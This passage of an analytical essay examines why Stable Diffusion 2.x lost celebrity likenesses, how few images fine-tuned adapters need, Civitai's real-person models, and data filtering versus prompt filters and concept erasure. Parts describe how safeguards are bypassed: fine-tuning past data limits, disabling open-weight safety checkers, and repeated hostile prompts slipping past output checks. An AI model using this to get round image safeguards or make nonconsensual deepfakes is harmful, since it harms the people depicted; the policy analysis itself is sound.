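Suppose that the encoder made no difference and that both models really need T images of a person. If only a share s of the counted images survived Stability AI's filters, the measured threshold for 2.1 would be T / s. Dividing 1.5's threshold by 2.1's gives the share that would have to survive for the filters alone to explain the rise:

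| Group | Share surviving, updated thresholds | Share surviving, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 60% | 69% |
| Politicians | 78% | 63% |
| Classical artists | 92% | 61% |
| Modern artists | 73% | 82% |

An adult-content filter should remove more pictures of celebrities than of politicians, and few paintings other than nudes. The updated figures partly fit this expectation, since celebrities lose the most and classical artists the least, but the first version's figures fit it badly because classical artists lose the most.

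Even with the updated figures, the adult-content filter would have to remove 22% of politicians' pictures, which seems too many for a group photographed mostly in formal clothes. Another cause probably accounts for most of that loss. If that cause also reduced celebrities' pictures to 78%, the filter would only need to remove about a quarter of the remainder to bring the share to 60%. That is plausible for a cutoff of 0.1, though most of 2.1's final training used the much looser cutoff of 0.98. The thresholds are also too uncertain to support a calculation this precise.

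The aesthetic filter is one possible cause of the remaining loss. It may have kept most paintings but discarded plain press photographs, which would fit the high survival rate for classical artists and the lower rate for politicians. The minimum image size could also have removed more images from some groups than from others.

### The same chef at both thresholds

The change of dataset may explain much of the rise in the threshold for celebrities, even without the effect of a filter. In the results from the paper's first version, the threshold falls at the same person for both models, the American chef Grant Achatz. He has 364 images in the English data used for 1.5's counts and about 527 in the LAION-5B data used for 2.1's. Both models seem to start producing likenesses at about the same point in the list of celebrities, and the threshold is higher for 2.1 partly because Verma and colleagues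 counted more images of the people near that point.

Achatz is typical in this respect. Twelve celebrities have between 351 and 389 images in the English data, close to the threshold, and all of their counts rise in the LAION-5B data, by a median of about 37%. The celebrity threshold rose by 45% in the first version and 66% in the updated version, so the recount could explain most of the 45% rise and more than half of the 66% rise.

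Many of the extra images have captions in other languages, and Stability AI mostly did not use those images to train version 2. The count rises from 2,864 to 11,773 for Penélope Cruz and from 1,821 to 6,180 for the French actress Léa Seydoux.

The two counts may also differ in how they treat dead links. Verma and colleagues write that they counted the confirmed pictures of anyone with fewer than 100,000 candidates, which should give whole numbers. But their LAION-5B counts include fractions, such as 527.5 for Achatz, so they must have scaled these counts somehow. If they scaled up only the LAION-5B counts to make up for dead links, those counts would be about a third higher as a result.

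A fairer comparison would plot 2.1's scores against the English counts after applying Stability AI's filters. Verma and colleagues already have the scores and the unfiltered English counts, so at least plotting those would be easy. If 2.1's threshold for celebrities fell back to about 364, there would be no rise left to attribute to the encoder or the filter.

Even then, 2.1 could still draw everyone above the threshold somewhat worse than 1.5 does, because the threshold only marks where likenesses start to appear. We would also learn little about 2.0, whose threshold nobody seems to have estimated.

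### Aliases and group photographs

Some people don't fit the estimated threshold. Most of those the model draws well despite a low image count have more images under another name, as Thandiwe Newton does. The same happens with artists. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa had 19 images under his full name and 15,850 under just "Mossa".

Some names have plenty of images but still produce a poor likeness. Verma and colleagues found no single cause, but about 20% of these cases involved people who mostly appear in group photographs. They include Cacee Cobb; Sofia Hellqvist, a Swedish princess who was alone in only 67 of her 1,296 images; and Charli D'Amelio, a TikTok star who was alone in 82 of her 472.

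Group photographs may also explain why celebrities need more training images than politicians. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many pictures showing them alone as celebrities did. If the model learns a face mainly from solo portraits, the total number of images is only a rough measure of how many useful ones it has. An adult-content filter could then hurt the model's ability to depict actresses more than its overall removal rate suggests, if it removes many of their close-up portraits and keeps pictures of them in a crowd.

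### Keeping someone below the threshold

A developer who wanted to use these results to keep a person out of a model would first need to find every name the captions use for that person, including old spellings, stage names, titles and names in other scripts. Deleting "Thandiwe Newton" from the captions but leaving "Thandie Newton" would have done almost nothing to keep her out of the model.

Verma and colleagues provide some evidence of how many images a search for one name can miss. They used face recognition to look for ten very famous people in 100,000 random LAION images. They found Kate Middleton's face in 34 images and Abraham Lincoln's in 52, but only one caption for each mentioned them by that name. They conclude that their counts miss little, because even Lincoln's uncounted pictures make up only 0.05% of the sample. But 0.05% of 2.3 billion images is more than a million, and they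 counted only 70,722 images of him.

Some of those matches may be errors, and the model learns little about whose face a picture shows if the caption doesn't name the person. But captions could easily call Middleton "the Duchess of Cambridge" instead of using her name, so a developer would have to search for her titles too.

The developer would also need a margin of safety. In the fine-tuning test, 100 photographs produced an average score of 0.16, well short of the target but more than twice the score with 50. For one person in the group, 200 clear portraits might be enough for a good likeness. Verma and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other models or datasets, and a larger model might need fewer images.

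A developer would have to remove nearly all images of a very famous person to get below the threshold. The English data has 89,616 images of Johnny Depp, so getting below 371 would mean removing 99.6% of them. For Samuel L. Jackson, who has 20,100, it would mean removing 98%. A developer could do this deliberately by searching for their names, but a filter for sexual content would be very unlikely to remove so many of their images.

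These counts are further evidence that the filter isn't the only reason 2.0 depicts the most famous actors poorly. Even if 2.0 needed ten times as many images as 1.5, the filter would have had to remove about 96% of Depp's pictures to bring him below the threshold. Robert Downey Jr. isn't among the 400 celebrities, but he probably has tens of thousands of images too, so a shortage of captioned photographs probably doesn't explain 2.0's poor likeness of him.

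### Testing for a face without photographs

Verma and colleagues' method requires the training captions, which the makers of many newer models do not publish. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs neither captions nor photographs of the person. It works because a model draws roughly the same face each time if it has learned the person's likeness, and a variety of plausible faces if it hasn't.

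They took 1,269 names from English Wikipedia, ranging from Shakira to people whom few readers look up. For each one, they made up a similar but unfamiliar name, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. They generated four pictures for every real and altered name and turned the faces into embeddings e₁ to e₄. The main score, called dispersion, is

δ = ¼ Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

where ē is the average of the four embeddings. A low δ means that the four faces are alike. A second score compares a name's average face with those of all the other names and records the closest match. Unfamiliar names tend to produce generic faces that resemble one another, so a close match suggests that the model doesn't know the person.

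Alper and colleagues tested SDXL, its faster version SDXL-Turbo, and two Flux models, but not Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 or 2.1. To check the method, they measured how closely the generated faces matched each person's Wikipedia photograph. The two scores together accounted for 58% of the variation in that similarity in SDXL, and 33% to 44% in the other models.

The scores also distinguished real names from altered ones 79% of the time in SDXL, and 90% of the time for the more famous half of the list. For the least famous tenth, they were about as accurate as guessing in all four models, as expected if the models had learned no more about those people than about the invented ones.

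More famous people generally got better likenesses. The correlation between the logarithm of a person's Wikipedia page views and how closely the likeness matched their photograph was between 0.36 and 0.53, depending on the model. Page views therefore accounted for only about 13% to 28% of the variation. One likely reason is that they date from January 2026, long after these models were trained. A person who became famous in 2025 would count as famous here but might be missing from the training data. Page views also don't measure how many captioned portraits of someone are on the web.

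The face-recognition scores are more reliable for some groups than for others. In a check with 100 celebrities, the scores' correlation with human judgements of likeness was 0.56 overall, 0.74 for white people and 0.36 for Asian people. Some apparent differences in how well a model depicts different groups could therefore come from the measurement.

*Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis* (2023), which describes a method for adding new faces to Stable Diffusion, started with about 1,500 celebrity names and kept the 691 that passed a check of how well the model could draw them. This suggests that Stable Diffusion couldn't draw many celebrities well, but a single count can't show what changed between versions.

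The test by Alper and colleagues could show that for versions 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1 with about 10,000 pictures per version and no new training. Names with low dispersion in 1.5 and high dispersion in 2.0 would be good candidates for people whose likeness the newer model had lost.

The second score could help explain the picture of Downey that looked like Steve Carell. If 2.0 regularly drew Carell's face for Downey's name, its four pictures of Downey would resemble each other, and dispersion alone would suggest that the model could draw him. But Downey's average face would be unusually close to Carell's, which would point to confusion between the two names rather than a general inability to draw famous people.

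## Whether fine-tuning brings the missing people back

Whatever kept a celebrity out of version 2.0, anyone could download the weights and train the model on pictures of him. Mostaque was counting on this. According to The Decoder, he argued that removing something from a trained model is difficult and adding it is much easier. He therefore wanted Stability AI to leave contested material out of the shared model and let people add it to their own copies. This was the point of his comparison to a pizza base, and he told users on Discord that "if you want to add stuff add stuff".

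He was right that removal is harder. A U-Net stores what it has learned about an actor in many weights that it also uses to draw other people, so a developer can't simply delete it. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) review methods for making a finished model forget something and call most of them brittle, because the right prompts or a little more training can recover some of the material. If the model never learned the actor's face, there is no earlier knowledge of it to recover.

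But if adding a person is easy, people he would want to stop can do it too. Artnet News predicted within days that users would "almost certainly" undo the new limits quickly. A user quoted in Vincent's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* told others not to worry, because they would soon be able to make celebrity nudes and "anyway you already can". The last phrase refers to version 1.5, which was still available.

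### Why one more face needs few pictures

In pretraining, the U-Net learns what faces are, how they look from the side or in bad light, and how they change with age. It can then draw a wide range of faces, so to depict one more person, it only has to learn which face is that person's and which word should produce it.

Fine-tuning also concentrates on one person, whose pictures would be scattered among hundreds of millions of others in pretraining. It can get around a weak text encoder too, because the user can attach the face to any word with a distinctive embedding. It should therefore work whether the encoder or the filter caused the model to lose the ability to depict that person.

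Most of the shared models of real people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with n rows and n columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. W contains n² numbers and the correction only 2nr, with r much smaller than n. A correction this limited could hardly teach a model what a face is, but it can teach one particular face to a model that already draws faces well. The result is a small file, called an adapter, that other people can download and use with the same base model.

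Kamachee and colleagues say that DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that came out two months before version 2.0, needs three to five pictures. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that the descriptions of many shared models mention as few as 20 pictures, while some of the most popular models used around 200. One tutorial they cite advertises a training time of 15 minutes. These figures come from people promoting their own models and methods, and nobody scored the likenesses. In the test by Verma and colleagues, it took about 250 photographs of each of the ten politicians, but those photographs were mixed with many unrelated pictures.

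### A model that had hardly seen any art

The best controlled experiment is about artists' styles. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator almost entirely on photographs. They started with a large collection and discarded photographs whose captions or contents suggested art, which left 9.1 million. This filtering reduced the number of pictures containing any artwork from 315 to about 70 in samples of 10,000. They also replaced CLIP, which had learned from pictures of paintings, with BERT, an encoder trained only on text.

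They then trained an adapter for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings. In a user study, 76% of participants thought these adapters matched the artist's style better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did when prompted with the artist's name. The adapters also scored higher on the style-matching network made by Somepalli and colleagues, averaging 0.34 compared with 0.22 for version 1.4. Both averages are below 0.5, the cutoff below which a style is considered absent, though the two studies may not have averaged the scores in the same way.

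Prior training on art still helped. When Ren and colleagues used version 1.4 with a method for copying the style of a reference picture, participants preferred its results to the adapter's more than two thirds of the time. But the adapter they trained on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission, imitated his style well enough for him to recognize it. He thought the compositions were weak, but said of people who know his paintings, "They would spot it, and I spot it."

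Ren and colleagues also checked whether van Gogh's style was hidden in their model by searching for an embedding that would produce it, without changing the weights. The search succeeded with version 1.4 but failed with their own model, so the adapter must have added something new. The same search could also help with version 2.0, whose U-Net may have learned Greg Rutkowski's style without connecting it to his name. If the search brought the style back, that would be evidence that missing pictures weren't the cause, although a model trained on plenty of other fantasy art might come close without his pictures.

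Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect artists' styles. The same argument looks at least as strong for faces. Their model had seen almost no paintings, whereas even the strictly filtered 2.0 had seen a great many people, so it had much less to learn to depict one missing actor. But a likeness has to be more exact than a style, since an actor drawn with the wrong jaw looks like someone else, while a loose imitation of Matisse is still recognizable. Ren and colleagues also taught their model to draw one particular barn from seven photographs, which is closer to learning one particular person, but their only evidence is a few sample pictures.

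### Who users added

Civitai, a site for sharing image generators and adapters, opened in November 2022, the same month version 2.0 was released. Hawkins and colleagues found that by December 2024 it had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. Almost 2,400 of the models appeared in that last month. The researchers also examined by hand a smaller sample from Civitai and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 models of real people in that sample, 96% depicted women.

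Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found nearly the same total with a different method. They used Civitai's own flag for models of real people instead of the creators' tags, and counted 33,804 adapters, or 15% of all those on the site. To identify the people, they gave the adapters' names and tags to three language models. They kept an answer only if at least two models agreed on the person's name and country and all three agreed on the gender. That left 8,243 different people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men.

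The true number of people is probably higher, since a language model can only identify people who have a public record. Hawkins and colleagues found that more than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models also had an Instagram tag, and that one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

These file counts don't measure how good the likenesses are. Hawkins and colleagues made no pictures with the models, for ethical reasons, but they thought many of the example pictures on the site were almost indistinguishable from photographs.

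Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 46 depicted women in film or television and 25 depicted musicians. Version 1.5 could presumably draw many of them from their names alone, yet people still made adapters for them and downloaded those adapters in large numbers. Fine-tuning evidently gives users something a name in a prompt does not, perhaps a closer or more reliable likeness. If so, leaving a famous actress out of the base model does little to stop anyone who would have used an adapter anyway.

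### Most users never moved to version 2

Mostaque expected users to add what they wanted to the new base. Most of them seem to have kept the old one. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that users had derived from each generation of Stable Diffusion, in order to see how many were for sexual content. They report the number of sexual models and its ratio to the number of other models, from which one can estimate the total:

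| Base model | Sexual models | Ratio to other models | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 113,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 1,100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 47,000 |

Kamachee and colleagues present the 186 as a success for filtering the training data, though they allow that other differences between the models may have contributed. But the estimated total for 2.x is about 1% of the total for 1.x, so most of the drop reflects how few people built anything on version 2. The ratio is a fairer measure of the filter's effect, and it fell by a bit more than half. Even that may exaggerate the effect, because people who wanted sexual pictures had the most reason to stay with 1.5. None of these studies counts models of real people separately for 1.5 and 2.x.

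Adapters gave people another reason to stay with version 1.5. An adapter is a correction to particular weights, so one made for 1.5 doesn't fit version 2's U-Net. Anyone who switched would have been unable to use the adapters they had collected. In January 2025, at least 20 of the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai were for version 1.5, according to Wagner and Cetinic's list, though lifetime downloads favour older files.

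Users did switch models when a new one suited them better. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, another image generator with open weights. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai depicted real people.

Withdrawing version 1.5 did not end its use either. The company Runway had created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the Stanford researcher David Thiel wanted companies to withdraw models that could still produce images of child abuse. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

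By 7 September, volunteers had posted a copy on the same site. A saved Hugging Face list shows 3.77 million monthly downloads for that copy, and a later list shows 2.36 million. An unknown share of these downloads comes from programs and repeat users, but the numbers are high enough that the model is clearly still in use.

The official downloads of version 2 are gone too. Users have found only an error message at Stability AI's Hugging Face pages for 2.0 and 2.1, and the reason is unclear. Copies of these models also survive. Hugging Face has hosted a conversion of the smaller 2.1 model for Apple devices, and Microsoft's model catalogue lists the larger 2.1 model on its page *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*.

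### What hosting sites took down

Sites that host adapters can remove them, as Civitai did in 2025. It first made content based on real people harder to find and ended payments for it, according to the technology news site 404 Media. On 22 May it announced a complete ban in *Policy Update* (2025), covering celebrities, influencers and private individuals, even in pictures suitable for children. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai said it needed the change to continue talks with payment companies, and it also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. That summer Tensor.Art, a similar site, announced what it called temporary restrictions on models of celebrities. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* attributes those restrictions to payment companies as well.

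Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but users had organised to save them. 404 Media found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, under generic names that hid their purpose (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). According to Kamachee and colleagues, some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

That is bad for anyone whose model was among the 5,000, but about nine in ten of the deleted models did not turn up there, and the ones that did were harder to find. Many more copies must exist on private computers, where nobody can count them.

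### Whether a little effort deters anyone

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still worthwhile after some unsafe models become public. They point out that many of the people who make sexual deepfakes (convincing fake pictures of real people) are teenagers with little technical skill, and a modest obstacle might stop them. They also cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The piracy research is a better analogy for Civitai's ban than for version 2.0, because it concerns how easily people can find something that already exists.

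The figures from Civitai are more direct evidence. All the "Celebrity" models came from only 2,804 users, one of whom uploaded 975, and the models averaged more than 400 downloads each. So the great majority of users apparently preferred downloading a model to making one. Making one is quick, but even that effort seems to deter people. Once one person has made an adapter and a site hosts it, everybody else can skip that work. If a famous actress's name is missing from the base model, a casual user then only has to find an adapter and download it.

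Moderately famous people probably benefit more than celebrities from being left out of the training data. A base model trained on a few hundred captioned pictures of a regional politician may be able to draw her. If the developer leaves her out, there may be no adapter of her to download, and someone who wants a fake picture of her would then have to collect photographs and train a model, which many people won't bother to do.

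Leaving names out of the base model makes no difference to someone with hardly any public pictures, because no base model knew their name. The danger to them comes entirely from fine-tuning, which may need only a few photographs from social media or a school yearbook. Civitai let users offer rewards for models they wanted, and 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one request for a model of a private person with no significant presence online.

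Version 2.0 also lacked sexual images, and that omission could help protect a private person. To make a sexual picture of a classmate with that model, someone would have had to teach it both the face and the sexual content, or find an adapter for the sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues make a similar argument for filtering such material from training data. But the protection depends on people using the filtered model, and version 1.5 was still available to download.

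A developer could also try to make the base model resist fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues describe a method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones. Doing the same for faces would be harder, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it has consented. A model that couldn't learn any new faces would also stop users from adding themselves or their families, which is the kind of freedom Mostaque's "pizza base" was supposed to give them.

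## Limits in the training data compared with limits on prompts and outputs

Stability AI filtered version 2.0's training data largely because it was giving the model away. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge compared the company with Midjourney, a rival whose image generator runs only on its own servers. Midjourney can train on sexual images because it can refuse prompts. Stability AI had to filter the training data instead, which the commenter thought harmed the results much more than refusing prompts would.

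To limit likenesses, developers can likewise either keep a person's captioned pictures out of the training data, or let the model learn the person's face and stop users from requesting or receiving images of it.

### The case for limiting the data

A limit in the training data is built into the model's weights, so every copy has it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone with version 1's code could switch off its safety checker. If the U-Net never learned a face, however, a user has to fine-tune the model to generate it. A limit in the data also remains if the company closes, whereas a prompt filter works only while a company pays for the servers and keeps its list of names up to date.

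A public dataset also lets outsiders check who is in it. Romero argued in The Algorithmic Bridge that Stability AI could therefore let artists opt in or out of future versions. He didn't know whether it would, but Mostaque told The Verge that it would.

A promise to let people opt out of training data is easier to keep for artists than for actors. A painter can search for her name and object to the use of her own paintings. An actor may appear in tens of thousands of pictures, most of them owned by photographers and agencies, so an opt-out for likenesses would have to cover the person instead of particular files. Mostaque's promise also applied only to future models, so if an artist withdrew in 2023, every copy of version 1.5 would still have been trained on that artist's work.

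The main drawback of filtering the training data is that mistakes are expensive to fix. A developer who later finds that the filter missed someone or removed the wrong pictures has to repeat much of the training or patch the finished model.

The filter also did not fully stop the model from producing explicit pictures. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests through versions 1.4 and 2.0 and checked the results with a nudity detector. The detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from 2.0, a drop of only about half, even though the filter's cutoff was strict enough to discard harmless portraits.

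### The case for limiting prompts and outputs

A hosted service can block one name within hours without affecting others. It can also consider what an image shows, not just whom, so it could allow a cartoon of a president asleep at a budget meeting but block a fake photograph of his arrest. A model that never learned the president's likeness cannot produce either image.

OpenAI relied on this flexibility in March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation* quotes the company as "not blocking the capability to generate adult public figures" at launch, and calls this much more permissive than its policy for DALL-E. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, published on Reservoir Samples, OpenAI's Joanne Jang wrote that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted are hard to separate. OpenAI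 did not want to decide who was important enough to protect, she wrote, so it set up an opt-out list instead. BGR thought it a problem that OpenAI was letting ChatGPT make deepfakes so easily.

An opt-out list of this kind can take effect without retraining, which is a big advantage over Mostaque's version. But it leaves the work to the person depicted, who has to know that the list exists and that the model can draw them. A regional politician, unlike a film star, probably has no agent to handle this.

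Users can also supply the face themselves. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a model that can transform pictures it is given. If someone uploads a photograph of a colleague, the model doesn't need to have learned the colleague's name, so keeping that name out of the training data would make almost no difference. Only a check on the upload, the request or the result can help. This seems to me the best argument for limits on prompts and outputs, now that so many generators accept pictures.

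OpenAI has published figures on how well its checks work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test with prompts written to provoke pictures that break its rules. One check reads the prompt, and another examines any uploaded pictures and the finished image. The model has an instant mode and a slower "thinking" mode:

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
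| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Share of those caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The checks missed a larger share of bad pictures in thinking mode, but that mode produced fewer of them, so in both modes the bad pictures that got through made up just under 1% of all pictures. That rate is low for hostile prompts, but a patient user could still get a bad picture through by trying a hundred times. A service can respond to such repeated attempts. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, people who get around its safeguards may lose access.

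These figures cover every kind of violation, including violence and sexual content, so they don't show how often a forbidden likeness gets through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* comes a little closer, with a category that combines "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious figures and attempts to trick the model. In that category, the two new models' safeguards let through a bad picture for between 1.5% and 1.6% of the test prompts, compared with 2.1% for Images 2.0, and the difference was not statistically significant. The category also treats religious satire as something to guard against, so a service that could allow satire doesn't always do so.

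The 2.5 card also mentions filtering the training data to reduce personal information, so OpenAI uses both kinds of limit. The card does not mention the 2025 opt-out list, so it is unclear whether public figures can still use that list. Images 2.5 is no longer the newest version, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for Images 2.6.

### How Sora failed to protect real people

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own app, on 30 September 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* cites an NPR report of realistic videos that showed Martin Luther King stealing from a grocery store. Other videos featured Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X.

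King's family complained, and by 17 October OpenAI and his estate had issued a joint statement. According to the statement, there are "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but public figures and their families should ultimately control their likeness (Graves, 2025, *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*). Representatives of the dead could now ask OpenAI to stop a likeness from being used, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Days later, in a second statement with people from Hollywood, OpenAI promised to better protect the voice and likeness of anyone who had not opted in and to respond quickly to complaints.

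The rules seem to have been partly at fault. If OpenAI saw a free-speech interest in videos of historical figures, its filters may have let the King videos through because they were not set to block them. Leaving King out of the training data would have prevented the grocery-store video, but also a reconstruction of one of his speeches for a history class.

The case supports both sides of the argument. OpenAI changed its rules within three weeks, as far as is known without retraining anything, whereas a developer with open weights could only have released a new model and hoped that people switched. But OpenAI acted only after the families had seen the videos, and changing the rules doesn't remove copies users have already shared. OpenAI has since closed Sora, according to a notice on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, while copies of Stable Diffusion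 1.5 are still in use.

### GLIDE, a generator trained without people

OpenAI had earlier tried a much stricter data limit than Stability AI's. It kept its best image generator from *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) private because it worried about deepfakes and disinformation. It released a smaller model, GLIDE (filtered), after trying to remove every picture of a person from that model's training data.

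OpenAI built the filter for pictures of people by labelling several thousand pictures by hand, running three crops of each through a CLIP image encoder, and training a classifier on the averaged embeddings. They set it to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people, which presumably meant discarding many pictures without people. An early version overlooked people in poor light or partly hidden, so they switched to a CLIP model that uses smaller image patches. The final classifier missed nobody in a test on 1,024 pictures. Together with filters for violence and hate symbols, it cut several hundred million captioned pictures to about 67 million, according to the *Model Card* for GLIDE (filtered).

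The test could have missed some pictures of people. If one in 1,000 of the remaining pictures showed a person, a sample of 1,024 would contain none about a third of the time, and the full set would still include some 67,000 pictures of people. If these were spread over many different people, the model would hardly learn anyone's face from them. Before the release, Nichol and colleagues tried to get recognisable pictures of humans with adversarial prompts and failed.

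This is good evidence that limiting the training data can work, even without a list of names. However, GLIDE (filtered) drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less accurately than an unfiltered model of the same size, although the filters targeted neither. It was also worse at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. Nichol and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset caused the problem with the symbols. The two models' training pictures also came from largely different collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

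The limit also had gaps. A user could still supply a picture of a person and have the model repaint part of it. Nichol and colleagues also connected the model to a public program in which CLIP, trained on unfiltered pictures, steers each step towards a better match with the prompt. The pair produced some face-like objects and recognisable expressions, which shows that a second model can supply some of what the first one lacks. An older public generator did about as well with the same program, so the release probably added little risk.

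Few people would want a general-purpose image generator that can't draw people. *Generated Faces in the Wild* (Borji, 2023) reports that OpenAI took a milder approach with DALL-E 2, adding safeguards in training to keep it from memorising faces that often appear online. Borji found that DALL-E 2's faces in everyday scenes were less realistic than Stable Diffusion's, and he lists the safeguards as one possible reason. He didn't test this explanation, and he had only 676 faces from DALL-E 2.

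### Stock photographs and rewritten captions

A developer can also keep plenty of people in the data while leaving out most of the famous names. In 2023, Getty Images launched a generator trained on its creative stock, without its news photographs. Stock pictures mostly show paid models whom the captions don't name, while captioned pictures of actors and politicians are mostly press photographs. A model trained this way can learn a great deal about faces without learning many of the names that go with them. Version 2.0's filter did nearly the reverse, since it removed pictures of many ordinary people and left most pictures of the best-known men. However, Getty's approach requires a large licensed library, and the resulting model can't illustrate the news.

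Rewriting the captions can have a similar effect without removing any pictures. Alt-text often describes a picture badly, so some developers have another model write a better description. If that model doesn't recognise Penélope Cruz, or avoids naming people, it may write "a woman in a red dress at a film premiere". The generator then can't learn to link her name to her face from that picture.

For Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024, Stability AI used original captions for half of the training examples and machine-written ones for the other half. It was concerned that a generator trained only on machine-written captions might lose the ability to depict things missing from the captioning model's knowledge. This mixture reduces the number of captions with names but does not eliminate them. Suppose that the machine-written captions omit every name and that the new generator needs 371 captioned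 pictures of a celebrity, as Verma and colleagues estimated for version 1.5. Someone with 1,000 pictures would keep about 500 with her name, which is above the threshold, while someone with 600 would keep about 300 and fall below it. The generator would therefore lose moderately famous people first, even though nobody had selected them for removal.

### The weak celebrity likenesses in Flux

People have had much the same argument about Black Forest Labs' Flux models as about version 2.0. Alper and colleagues note that users have found Flux weak at depicting celebrities, and that people on GitHub and Reddit suspect the cause is either rewritten captions or deliberate deletion of personal names. Neither explanation has been confirmed. The company hasn't fully disclosed its training data, so outsiders can't search the captions as they could with LAION's.

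The available tests are evidence against a complete deletion. Using the faces that each of the two Flux models drew, Alper and colleagues could tell real names from slightly altered ones 75% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the more famous half of their list. If training had removed every name, the rate should have been closer to 50%, although a text encoder that already knew the names could have raised it somewhat.

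Flux still seems fully able to depict the most famous people. In *GEM* (2026), a paper on making Flux forget particular people, all 100 of the unedited model's pictures of Albert Einstein and all 100 of Angela Merkel counted as recognisable. Rewritten captions would explain this better than deliberate deletion, since a captioning model might well name Einstein, while anyone deleting politicians would surely have started with people like Merkel. But the test covered only five people, too few to settle the matter, and Flux may also be weak at celebrities because of how its makers tuned it for attractive pictures.

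### Erasing a person from a finished model

Concept erasure is a compromise between the two approaches. A developer changes a trained model's weights so that the model no longer responds to a particular name. Like a limit on the training data, the change remains when the weights are copied, but it can target one person and takes very little computation.

Gandikota and colleagues developed an early method that needs only the name and no pictures. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains the edited one towards this target:

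ε_θ(z, c, t) ← ε\*(z, t) − η [ε\*(z, c, t) − ε\*(z, t)]

ε_θ is the edited model's estimate of the noise, ε\* is the frozen copy's estimate, z is the noisy grid, t is the position in the noising schedule and c is the name. The part in brackets is how much the name changes the frozen copy's estimate. Subtracting it pushes the picture away from what the name used to produce, and η controls how strongly. For artists' names, Gandikota and colleagues changed only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and this had little effect on other styles. The training took 1,000 small steps.

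Faces are harder to separate than styles. *GEM* tested removing Einstein and Merkel, separately, from Flux, and measured how well the model could still depict Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama. In the result the paper highlights, its new method left the target recognisable in 2 of 100 pictures and kept 90% of the recognisable pictures of the other three people. Gandikota and colleagues' method kept about 83%, and another method removed the target completely but kept only 31%. Even in the best result, removing one person damaged the model's likenesses of the other three.

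*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) attributes this to the features that all faces share in a model. It erased Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion and measured how much the pictures of other people changed with FID, a standard measure on which a lower score means less change. With an earlier method, the score was 13.11 for Tom Cruise and between 5.08 and 6.68 for three women. A new method that tries to separate Lee's own features from those of faces in general reduced Cruise's score to 5.89.

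Removing several people at once is closer to what a developer would need. *TEA* (2026) removed one, five or ten celebrities from version 1.4 and tested the model on 100 others each time. It also counted how many pictures contained a face, because a model that drew no faces would otherwise appear to have removed the celebrities successfully. At least 96.8% of the pictures for the erased names still contained one. The method changes only the text encoder, so changing the encoder can be enough to remove a likeness from a finished model. That makes Mostaque's explanation for 2.0 more plausible in principle, though 2.0's U-Net could have adapted to its new encoder during training.

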